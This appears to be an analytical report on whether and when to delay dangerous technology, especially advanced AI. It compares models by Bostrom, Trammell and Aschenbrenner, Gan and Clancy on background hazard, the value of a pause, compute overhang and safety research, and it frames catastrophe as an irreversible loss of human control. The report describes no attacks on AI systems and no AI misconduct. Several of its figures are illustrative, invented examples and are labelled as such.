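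The age pattern in this poll fits the table above, though only weakly. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that 70% of people under 30 wanted slower development, compared with 60% of those aged 60 or over. But in a poll from around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Age seems to affect people's opinions much less than it affects their life expectancy. Bostrom suggests several reasons why opinions may not follow life expectancy, including that some groups may think the technology is riskier than others do.

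Someone who says that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs or schools rather than extinction. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked 2,000 American adults a more direct question, and 64% did not want anyone to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute has a stake in the answer, and the question as reported did not mention what people might lose by waiting.

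The institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in the same month, October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and five Nobel laureates.

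The second condition is close to Häggström's demand for majority consent, and the first helps make that consent informed. Together they give the delay only a vague end point, because the statement doesn't specify what launch risk counts as safe, how much support is enough, or what should happen if scientists never agree. It also puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to launch, as the strong precautionary principle does, and requires nobody to justify the deaths that occur during the delay.

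The public may be harder to persuade than the scientists. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 34% who would allow superhuman AI once developers had shown it to be safe and 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. Some of the 30% might change their minds if the technology became visibly safer. If none did, a launch that required two-thirds support would need about 95% of everyone else to agree.

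## The danger of standing still

So far this report has used an illustrative figure for the background hazard, usually 0.1% a year. The second premise of the case for delay is that waiting adds less danger than it removes from the launch, and whether that is true depends on the real figure. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people underrate the danger of waiting, and that anyone who wants humanity to survive should usually want technology to advance faster.

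### Hazard multiplied by time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level brings dangers, such as the ability to engineer viruses, and protections, such as vaccines. People pass through every level once, so the total hazard is the hazard rate at each level times the years spent there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ h(A) / s(A) dA.

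Here A is the level of technology, h(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and s(A) is the speed at which people move through it. The chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is e^(−X). Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster can only lower X or leave it unchanged.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people have to get through two dangerous levels before they reach a safe one.

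| Level of technology | Hazard per year | Years at present speed | Hazard added | Years at double speed | Hazard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.1% | 50 | 5% | 25 | 2.5% |
| A more dangerous one | 0.3% | 50 | 15% | 25 | 7.5% |
| A safe one | 0 | for ever | 0 | for ever | 0 |

At the present speed the total is 20%, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. Doubling the speed cuts the total to 10% and the chance of catastrophe to under 10%.

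People living through the faster version might think it had made them less safe. The dangerous level arrives after 25 years instead of 50, so the total hazard over the next 50 years is 10% instead of 5%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in slides for an economics conference that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down, while concern for the long term is a reason to speed up. In the earlier sections, by contrast, people who cared about future generations wanted the longer delay.

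Stopping forever is the worst choice in this model. At today's level, the hazard is 0.1% a year, but after 200 years the total risk equals that of the whole journey to safety, and it keeps rising toward certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

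If no level of technology is ever safe enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any ordinary speed. A temporary burst of progress would not change that. A permanent increase in speed might still help if the hazard falls as technology advances, but too slowly to make X finite. For example, suppose the hazard is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology. The total hazard grows without limit if technology grows in proportion to time, but it is finite if technology grows with the square of time, so people have a chance of avoiding catastrophe.

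A temporary delay is much less serious than a permanent stop. In the example, pausing for ten years at today's level and then continuing at the old speed raises the total hazard from 20% to 21%. If people make up the lost ten years while passing through the dangerous level, the total falls to 18%, because they spend ten years at a hazard of 0.1% a year instead of 0.3%. However, a sudden jump after a pause may itself be dangerous.

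### How wealth might buy safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect a safe level of technology. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it looks reckless to hurry on in the hope that the trend will reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that people are willing to pay more for safety as they get richer.

In the second model, technology limits how much people can consume, and each year they decide how much of that to give up to reduce the hazard. With the figures used in the simulation, giving up a tenth of possible consumption cuts the hazard by 19%. If technology becomes twice as productive and people spend the whole gain on safety, they consume as much as before and face half the hazard.

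At first people give up no consumption for safety, because they are fairly poor and more consumption is worth a lot to them. The hazard therefore rises with technology. As in Jones's model, people value extra consumption less relative to staying alive as they get richer, so they spend more on safety until the hazard starts to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Survival is possible in the model only if relative risk aversion is above 1.

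Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at 0.1% a year. In their simulation, it rises for about 25 more years, to just under 0.2%, and then declines. The chance of survival from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, halting all technology for ten years would lower the chance of survival by roughly two-thirds of a percentage point. In the earlier example, ten years of safety work cut launch risk from 50% to 17%. Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about everything, their model gives only a very small reason not to delay a launch that dangerous.

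Some evidence suggests that richer societies pay more for safety. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) notes that a growing share of research spending goes to health, and that the amount American firms and others pay to comply with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this money protects people from ordinary accidents and illness. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, people spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a lot of relevant spending.

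Critics doubt that wealth will reduce the worst dangers. The forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports Thorstad's objection to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model, in which consumption drives the risk. Thorstad thinks new technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, so a willingness to consume less may not reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, which makes the hazard depend directly on technology, survives this criticism.

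Rivalry between countries is harder for Trammell and Aschenbrenner to answer, because the planner in their model acts for everyone and has no rivals. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier forum discussion, argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and will do so however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result, but say the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments already spend far less on preventing catastrophe than even their present citizens' interests would justify. If that continues, growth will bring new dangers without the spending meant to control them.

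### When going slower is safer

The first model applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Speeding up one dangerous technology alone can easily make things worse. If biologists learn to engineer viruses ten years sooner but vaccines don't arrive any earlier, people spend ten extra years exposed to the new viruses without vaccines.

Slowing down also helps when safety improves with the calendar rather than with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with two variables. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of a technology that gets more dangerous as it advances. The second variable, x, falls as policies and safety tools improve, and it follows a fixed timetable whatever happens to A:

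A = (1 + t)^k and x = 1 / (1 + t)².

The hazard at time t is then (1 + t)^(k−2), where k measures how fast the technology advances. When k is below 1, the total hazard over all time is 1 / (1 − k). With k at one half, the total is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If the technology advances faster, with k at one and a half, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

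In this example, standing still is the safest choice. If k is zero, technology stays where it is while x keeps falling, and the chance of survival is about 37%. The claim that stagnation makes catastrophe certain therefore holds only if nothing else makes the world safer in the meantime. It fails if people can go on negotiating treaties, improving safety tools or studying a technology they have decided not to launch. Binder's model includes this kind of progress, because launch risk falls while people wait.

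Step risk is the remaining exception. Suppose each new technology is a dangerous experiment, and running experiments faster doesn't make any one of them riskier. At double speed, people run twice as many experiments a year for half as many years, so the total risk is the same. But if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total risk doubles.

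Spending on safety can soften this effect. One wastewater monitoring system can watch for leaks from many laboratories at once, so it protects people more cheaply when the experiments happen at the same time. Not all safety measures can be shared this way, since every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. With the figures in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, once people have begun to spend on safety, briefly speeding up raises total risk only if yearly risk rises faster than the fifth power of speed. But in the simulation that spending begins about 25 years from now, and until then speeding up raises total risk whenever yearly risk rises more than in proportion to speed.

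### The latest version

In December 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab posted a new version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. In the 2024 draft, they argued that acceleration usually lowers risk, except where policy fails badly or speed itself is dangerous. In the new abstract, they instead describe a growth rate that minimises risk, which is "typically positive and may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). Until growth reaches that rate, people can have both more consumption and more safety by speeding up, but going faster than that would make them less safe.

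This more careful claim still rules out permanent stagnation in a dangerous world, but it leaves open whether the world is now moving too slowly or too fast. Suppose a stretch of progress would take ten years at the present speed, with a state risk of 0.1% a year and a total step risk of 4%. If the yearly step risk rises with the square of speed, the totals are as follows.

| Speed | State risk | Step risk | Total |
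|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| Present | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Half | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| A quarter | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| A tenth | 10% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| None | Grows without limit | 0 | Eventual catastrophe |

The safest speed here is above zero, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would expect, but it is half the present speed.

Readers have drawn different lessons from the new version. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in a business publication, quotes a passage explaining that the safest rate may be finite but stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The commentary concludes that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure", but the table shows that this doesn't follow. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, cites a version dated 5 January 2026 and summarizes it better, saying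 that faster growth can raise or lower existential risk, depending on how it affects protection.

### Delaying one technology

A result about progress in general does not settle whether to delay a single technology. While people postpone a gene drive or a superintelligence, research on vaccines, clean energy and everything else can continue, and people can still get richer, so most of the benefits that Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect from progress would still arrive. They say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and they support well-targeted safety measures that do little damage to progress elsewhere.

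Such a delay is only possible if people can separate one technology from the rest. In a 1955 article that Clancy discusses, *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would break down within about a decade, and that secrecy lasts perhaps half as long. Clancy replies that even a few years could be quite valuable if powerful AI is coming soon. A five-year separation might therefore be enough for a short delay, though not for a permanent ban.

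Delaying a dangerous technology may prolong other dangers that it would have reduced. An aligned superintelligence (one with the goals people intend) might prevent pandemics and wars, so postponing it means living with those dangers for longer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. If these guesses are right, delay lowers total risk unless each year without superintelligence adds more than about one point of risk from other sources.

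Natural dangers are far smaller than that. McAleese uses Ord's estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity's future in a century, so a year's delay adds only 0.0001%. Other new technologies are the larger worry. If engineered viruses or molecular machines arrive before superintelligence does, people will have to survive them without its help. So McAleese argues that whether to delay depends on how AI risk compares with the sum of all the other risks.

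Under Binder's rule, the one-point threshold is slightly too strict on delay. If the launch risk is 50%, waiting would still help until the other dangers reached about 2% a year. But McAleese's rate of safety progress is only a guess, and the comparison depends as much on that rate as on the other dangers.

Delay also leaves people exposed to the dangers of technology they have already launched. Gan separates the state risk of running today's AI models from the step risk of training stronger ones. A pause in training stops the step risk while it lasts, but existing models keep running and can still do harm. Slowing training without stopping it spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and reduces step risk only if people use the extra time for safety work. The background hazard during an AI delay should therefore include the AI that people already use.

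### How large is the background hazard?

The best evidence concerns natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, estimate that its annual risk is below 1 in 870,000, using the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. Such bounds can be inferred from how long our species has survived, which is about 300,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.

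Nothing like this is possible for dangers people have created recently. Nuclear weapons are about eighty years old, and surviving that long would be unsurprising even if the hazard were 1% a year. Counting past disasters doesn't help much either. Leigh cites a study that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in all. That record shows that terrorists have tried, but it is very little evidence of what they could do with better tools.

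Estimates of man-made risk are mostly judgements. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their 0.1% a year to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate change. Ord puts the total chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. Leigh says that surveys of experts have produced similar figures.

But this total includes the risk that launching AI ends in catastrophe, which Ord puts at about 10%. Someone deciding when to launch AI should not count that as a risk of waiting. Without it, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% over the century, or 0.08% a year. Surveys of AI researchers about the danger of advanced AI also measure launch risk, so they don't show how dangerous it would be to wait.

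The next table applies these figures to the earlier worked example, counting only humanity's survival.

| Background hazard | Rate per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction only, at the upper bound | 0.0001% | 102 years |
| Ord's estimate without AI | 0.08% | 40 years |
| Stern's figure | 0.1% | 38 years |
| Ten times Ord's estimate without AI | 0.8% | 19 years |

The estimates of background hazard differ by a factor of several thousand, but even the highest supports waiting almost two decades. Anyone who rejects a short delay as too dangerous has to show that the background hazard is far above these estimates or that safety progress would be much slower.

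Forecasting tournaments collect judgements more systematically. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Clancy treats as the best available source, 170 people debated 59 questions. About half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting shorter-term events. The two groups first discussed the questions separately and then in mixed groups, and the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions that would be resolved soon.

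For one question, participants estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. These are their median answers after the debates.

| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
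| Other pathogen, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 1% of humanity is roughly 0.36% between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.05% in the following half-century. That looks like a dangerous period that passes. The superforecasters' figures are about 0.06% and 0.05%, which is hardly a peak. Even after debate, the two groups disagreed about both the size of the danger and how it changes over time. These figures are well above the yearly chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic, because a pandemic could kill 1% of humanity without threatening its survival.

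### What a pause in science would gain and cost

Clancy uses these forecasts to ask whether faster science benefits people overall. The worry is that science will soon let small groups design viruses much deadlier than natural ones. In Clancy's model, the yearly risk jumps when that happens. Faster science brings that jump forward, but it also brings forward better health and higher incomes. A pause delays both the dangerous period and these improvements.

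A general pause in science would sacrifice large benefits. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. As long as the new dangers could not end civilisation, they would have to raise the annual death rate by about 0.15 percentage points to outweigh these benefits. In a population of eight billion, that is about 12 million extra deaths a year, or a fifth of the current total. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament both expected far fewer, though the experts' figure was 20 times the superforecasters'. On these forecasts, pausing science to prevent pandemics would do more harm than good.

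Timing also matters, because a pause could delay dangerous knowledge that people are close to acquiring, but if they already have it, a pause cannot take it back and would slow the work on vaccines and detection. Clancy finds that the case for science holds under different assumptions about when the danger begins, again provided that civilisation is not at stake.

Once extinction is possible, the answer depends on whose forecast one uses. The experts' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the experts' estimate makes speeding up science a mistake for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. If that threshold is inversely proportional to the estimated risk, the superforecasters' estimate would raise it to around 14,000 years.

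The disagreement about forecasts matters only for people who value the future at somewhere between these two thresholds. On either forecast, someone who counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average, should favour science, while someone who expects humanity to flourish for millions of years should be wary of speeding it up. With Thorstad's pessimistic figure of a 20% risk of extinction every century, the future is worth about 400 years, which is above the experts' threshold and far below the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

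Clancy also describes a case where slowing biology would be much more valuable. AI developers work mostly outside the universities and public laboratories that do most biological research, so AI might produce defences against engineered viruses just as soon even if biology slowed down. Speeding up biology could then give terrorists these weapons a few years before the defences existed, whereas a delay of the same length might prevent the attacks altogether. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's two-variable example in practice, and it favours holding back the most dangerous biological research while work on AI defences continues. It also makes delaying AI more dangerous, because a pause that held up those defences would leave people exposed for longer.

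## Whether waiting makes the technology safer, and when it does so most

The worked example in earlier sections assumed that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk every year. That figure was only illustrative. The first premise of the case for delay depends on the actual rate, because waiting helps only if people use the time to develop protections.

Nobody knows the actual rate of safety progress for AI. Gan's economic model gives the value of a month's delay at any assumed rate. The model's baseline result for when a pause does the most good is close to the opposite of Bostrom's answer.

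### The value of a month

Gan models a period of development instead of a single launch. The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The state risk of running the current AI and the step risk of training a stronger one both rise steeply, so three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Gan assumes that the danger then ends, for example because an AI that capable, if still under control, can help align its successors.

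Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge over the same period. Each month of research removes a certain fraction of all later hazard, and in the baseline the knowledge keeps its full value as AI gets stronger. Suppose a company stops making its AI more capable but carries on with safety research. Gan values a month of this at

m × A − w.

Here m is the rate at which research removes later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard during a pause, which comes from the AI that already exists. This is Binder's trade-off with the hazard still ahead in place of launch risk and the hazard from existing AI in place of the background hazard.

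A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. With Gan's figures for the start of the period, the value of a month is

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

Each additional month of pause removes less hazard, because there is less left to remove. A twelve-month pause therefore removes only as much as about 7.5 months would at the initial rate. This reduces the total hazard by 0.875, to 0.511, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

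Gan's calculation assumes that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk, because Gan chose the value of m that lowers it from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies, offers both percentages "for the sake of example" and stresses how uncertain they are. Its 40% is for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, not for a simple pause. The calculation therefore shows only how fast safety research would have to work for these guesses to be right, which is very fast: it would have to cut later hazard by 8.3% a month, or 64% a year.

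The same formula gives the effect of a year's pause at other rates, if the risk without a pause stays at 75%.

| Share of later hazard that a year of safety research removes | Risk of catastrophe after a year's pause at the start |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 64% (Gan's baseline) | 40% |
| 90% | 14% |

If safety research removes 10% of later hazard a year, as in the earlier worked example, the pause lowers the risk by only three points, but it is still worth having. A pause at the start breaks even at just 2% a year, because the existing AI is not yet very dangerous and nearly all the hazard is still ahead. The break-even rate would be the same if the risk without a pause were 10% instead of 75%, since the hazard ahead and the hazard during the pause would shrink in proportion. So a weak assumption about safety research is enough to justify a short early pause,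 but it takes a strong one to believe that the pause would make AI reasonably safe.

Devoting more computing power to safety research during the pause also helps, with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that a company at full speed devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and half to making AI more capable. Moving that half to safety gives the company eleven times as much computing power for safety but only about doubles the rate at which it learns about safety. Moving all its computing power to safety, which leaves none for serving customers, less than triples that rate. These increases in the rate of learning are also assumptions, and reflect Gan's view that companies learn a good deal about safety without dedicated computing power, for instance by studying the AI that customers already use.

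### When slowing down backfires

If safety research achieves nothing (the first row of the table), a year's pause at the start raises the risk by less than a percentage point, but other kinds of delay can do much more harm.

One rule in Gan's comparison cuts the share of computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 7.7%, which stretches the 18 months to 30. The slowdown adds state risk without reducing step risk, so if safety research is worthless, it raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, from 75% to about 80%. Another rule, which lets companies do AI research only with models that are 21 months old, raises the risk by 16.8 points because it slows development most near the end, when simply running the AI is most dangerous.

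But the first rule, which also sends a quarter of all computing power to safety research, raises the risk only if that research is almost useless. It still lowers the risk by 15 points if the research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, and raises it by 4.6 points if the research is a hundredth as productive.

A direct limit on monthly danger goes wrong much sooner. Gan simulates a company that slows down just enough to stay under such a limit and moves the computing power it saves into safety. If research is half as productive as assumed, the company finishes 25 months late and the total risk is 6.6 points higher than at full speed. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, it finishes 52 months late and the risk is 20 points higher. The monthly danger is lower, but it lasts for so many more months that the total is larger. (These comparisons hold the full-speed risk at 75%. If the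 AI itself is equally dangerous whatever the productivity of research, the full-speed risk is higher when research is weak, and at half productivity the limit still does some good.)

### Bostrom's case for pausing late

Bostrom expects waiting to improve safety most when a system is ready but not yet launched. Before then, safety researchers can study only weaker precursors and theorise about a design that nobody has settled. Once the system exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It fades as researchers use up the easiest improvements.

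In his multiphase model, safety work removes 5 or 10% of the remaining risk each year until the system exists. After that, the rates are as follows.

| Time since the system became ready | Share of remaining risk removed, per year |
|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5 or 10% |
| After that | 2% |

The launch risk falls by about 48% in the first 1.3 years after the system is ready. If it fell by a steady 10% a year, the same reduction would take more than six years.

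Bostrom then finds the best pause for people now alive, using the discounting and diminishing returns described earlier. If the system were ready today and the slower rate of 5% applied after the windfall, a launch risk of 5% would justify a pause of 3.6 months. A risk of 20% or 50% would justify 1.3 years, and a risk of 80% would justify 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends exactly when a stage in the table ends. It is best to wait while progress is fast and launch when it slows, so the stage lengths he assumed largely determine the answer.

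His advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then pausing before using it in full. Suppose that the system is five years away, that an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk, and that the steady rate of progress is 10% a year. If nobody can speed up the system's arrival, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after it arrives and launch 6.3 years from now, at a risk of about 15%. If the system were available now, the best plan would be to study it for 4.1 years and then launch at a risk of about 20%.

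Hurrying therefore makes the launch more dangerous in this example, and is worthwhile only because people now alive would otherwise die during the extra two years. Over a fixed 6.3 years, the risk would fall to the same 15% however people divided the time, as long as at least 1.3 years of it came after the system was ready. So someone who cares only about humanity's survival has good reason to insist on the late pause but no reason to rush towards it.

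The AI Futures Project also thinks delay helps more later in AI development, because smarter AI can then help with alignment and going too fast is more dangerous. It criticises fixed limits on research computing for adding most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. Gan uses the group's numbers but reaches a different result.

### Gan's case for pausing early

In Gan's baseline, a month's pause is most valuable at the start, when its value is 0.117. That value falls to zero just before month 16, after which an ordinary pause increases the total risk. Standing still becomes riskier over time because the available AI is more dangerous. New knowledge also helps less, because people have already faced much of the hazard it could have reduced.

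Much of the disagreement is about how safely people can hold a finished system. In Bostrom's main model, a system that nobody has launched is harmless, so people face only the ordinary death rate while researchers study it. In Gan's model, the AI is already at work in the world, and by the end of the 18 months the hazard of standing still is about 0.6 a month, roughly 250 times its initial level. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe in a single month would be 45%.

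Under Binder's rule, if the launch risk is 50%, Bostrom's windfall justifies waiting as long as the danger of holding the system is below about 10% a month. After the first 3.6 months, when progress slows, the limit falls to about 1.3% a month. A late pause therefore makes sense if people can keep the finished system securely contained, but little sense if the system is as dangerous in the laboratory as Gan assumes. Bostrom accepts that nearly finished AI could make the world more dangerous. In one of his scenarios, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months.

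The two models also differ on how research productivity changes. Gan's baseline research rate stays constant at 64% a year, which is close to the rate Bostrom expects only during the first few months of the windfall. To see when waiting is worthwhile, Gan changes two assumptions. Research may become three times as productive by the end of the period, and half the knowledge gained at the start may become useless by then. The next table gives the best time to start a 12-month pause that moves capability research into safety.

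| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

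The best time to start moves to the middle of the period only when later research is much more productive and early knowledge would not last. More productive research alone does not justify waiting, because what people learn early protects them for longer. Fading knowledge alone makes almost no difference.

Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only 3.1 points, from 30% to 27%. Starting late is a worse mistake if the baseline is right, since a pause that starts at month 9.2 leaves a risk of about 24% instead of 15%, and one that starts at month 15 leaves about 50%. This is a decent argument for starting early when it is unclear which row of the table applies.

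The argument is weaker if AI develops more slowly. When Gan stretches the 18 months to 36, the best start in the last row moves to month 26, and waiting until then gains about six points. Late pauses also look better if the danger continues after the period ends, because knowledge gained late then protects people for longer. If Bostrom is right that a finished system can be held safely, the main drawback of a late pause largely disappears.

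### Unused computing power

People may keep making chips while AI development is paused. An *overhang* is a stock of unused inputs, chiefly computing power, that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. AI might then advance explosively in a world that had not had a chance to get used to weaker versions.

Gan assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. After a one-year pause, the company has four times as much as when it stopped. Because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, the company resumes at twice its former speed. The advantage then shrinks, but at the end of the period the company is still moving about 35% faster than it would have been at the same level of capability without the pause.

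A pause can lower the total risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because people then spend less time at each dangerous level, which reduces state risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, to about 70%. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the AI that people have during the wait is already too dangerous.

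The result assumes that speed does not make any single step more dangerous. If the monthly step risk rose with the square of speed, as in one example in the previous section, the same early pause would raise the risk to about 78% instead of lowering it to 70%. Nobody knows which relationship is closer to the truth, so it is hard to say whether overhang helps or harms when research achieves nothing.

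A company could also use the extra computing power for safety instead of speed. After a year's pause, it can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety. Gan calls this plan *learn-then-replay*. In the strictest version, all computing power goes to safety research for a year. Development then follows the original schedule a year late, and any computing power it doesn't need stays in safety research.

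At the assumed productivity, this leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe. It keeps both of the regulator's promises described earlier, the limit on monthly danger and the limit on delay, as long as research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk is 8%. Whether both promises can be kept between 69% and the 57% minimum given earlier is an open question. Customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. In a milder version, the pause lasts seven and a half months and customers lose 4.1% of that value, but the risk is 8% even at the assumed productivity.

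All of this assumes that computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan's growth rate is high but not absurd. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and the company's forecast implies growth of perhaps 2.5 times a year until 2027. Those figures measure electrical power, so they understate the growth in computing, because newer chips do more per watt. But during a pause, companies would have less reason to buy so many chips, because they could not use them to build better AI.

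Slower growth in computing power might also slow the search for better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a result of spending on computing power. They conclude that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete should be proportional to growth in computing power. On that view, a pause that reduced investment would leave a smaller overhang in both hardware and software. But their model rules out runaway progress through software alone, so it is a doubtful guide to a period when AI does much of the research.

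### What happened with other technologies

The fear of overhang has little historical support. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend, an important input kept improving during the interruption, and progress then quickly returned to the trend. It found no good example.

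The closest example of a technology being held back and then catching up was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines already developed for aircraft. Records then rose very quickly for two years, but they never quite got back to the old trend, and another long pause followed. The capacity of optical cables shows a much neater pattern of pause and catch-up, but that pause came from a technical difficulty, not from anyone holding the technology back. The next generation of cables needed three new developments at once.

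A follow-up on the forum version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, considers naval tonnage between the world wars. The US navy's growth looks somewhat like overhang, but no other great power's does, and the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. The follow-up maintains that overhang is uncommon.

The AI Impacts study suggests several reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that regulators might close again, and the supply of inputs grows more slowly once a major customer stops buying. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) adds that developers learn from experience. A huge training run would go better if they had done one a tenth of the size the year before, so a company that skipped the smaller run cannot immediately reach the point it would otherwise have reached.

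The idea that a delayed technology fully catches up with its old trend would seem odd in other fields, such as nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, before stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Today's supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter rules could cut costs tenfold, but none of them expects the roughly millionfold cut that a return to the old trend would require.

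These reasons apply better to long bans than to a pause of a year. Few engineers would change careers over a twelve-month pause with a credible end date, and companies would probably keep building data centres to be ready when it ended. The record also mostly covers technologies with much less money at stake. AI Impacts itself still considers overhang a plausible danger, though not the most likely result of a pause. And if overhang is rare partly because temporary bans tend to become permanent, its rarity should not reassure anyone who eventually wants the technology.

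### Evidence that safety research works

Gan has no measurements of how much danger safety research removes, so the paper cites experts' judgements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that today's AI makes safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. In 2024, leading researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warned in *Science* that safety research was lagging.

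Both could be right, because safety research may be speeding up and still losing ground if the AI it is meant to control improves faster. A pause would then be especially useful, since it would stop the AI from improving while the research continued. But this depends on whether people can tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and it fears that regulators will struggle to separate them. It proposes making companies publish the results of their safety research, so that they would gain no advantage over competitors by passing off capability work as safety. Some overlap may be tolerable. In one of Gan's variants, a fifth of the computing power for safety also makes AI more capable, and a year's pause still cuts the risk by 49 points, compared with 55 when there is no overlap.

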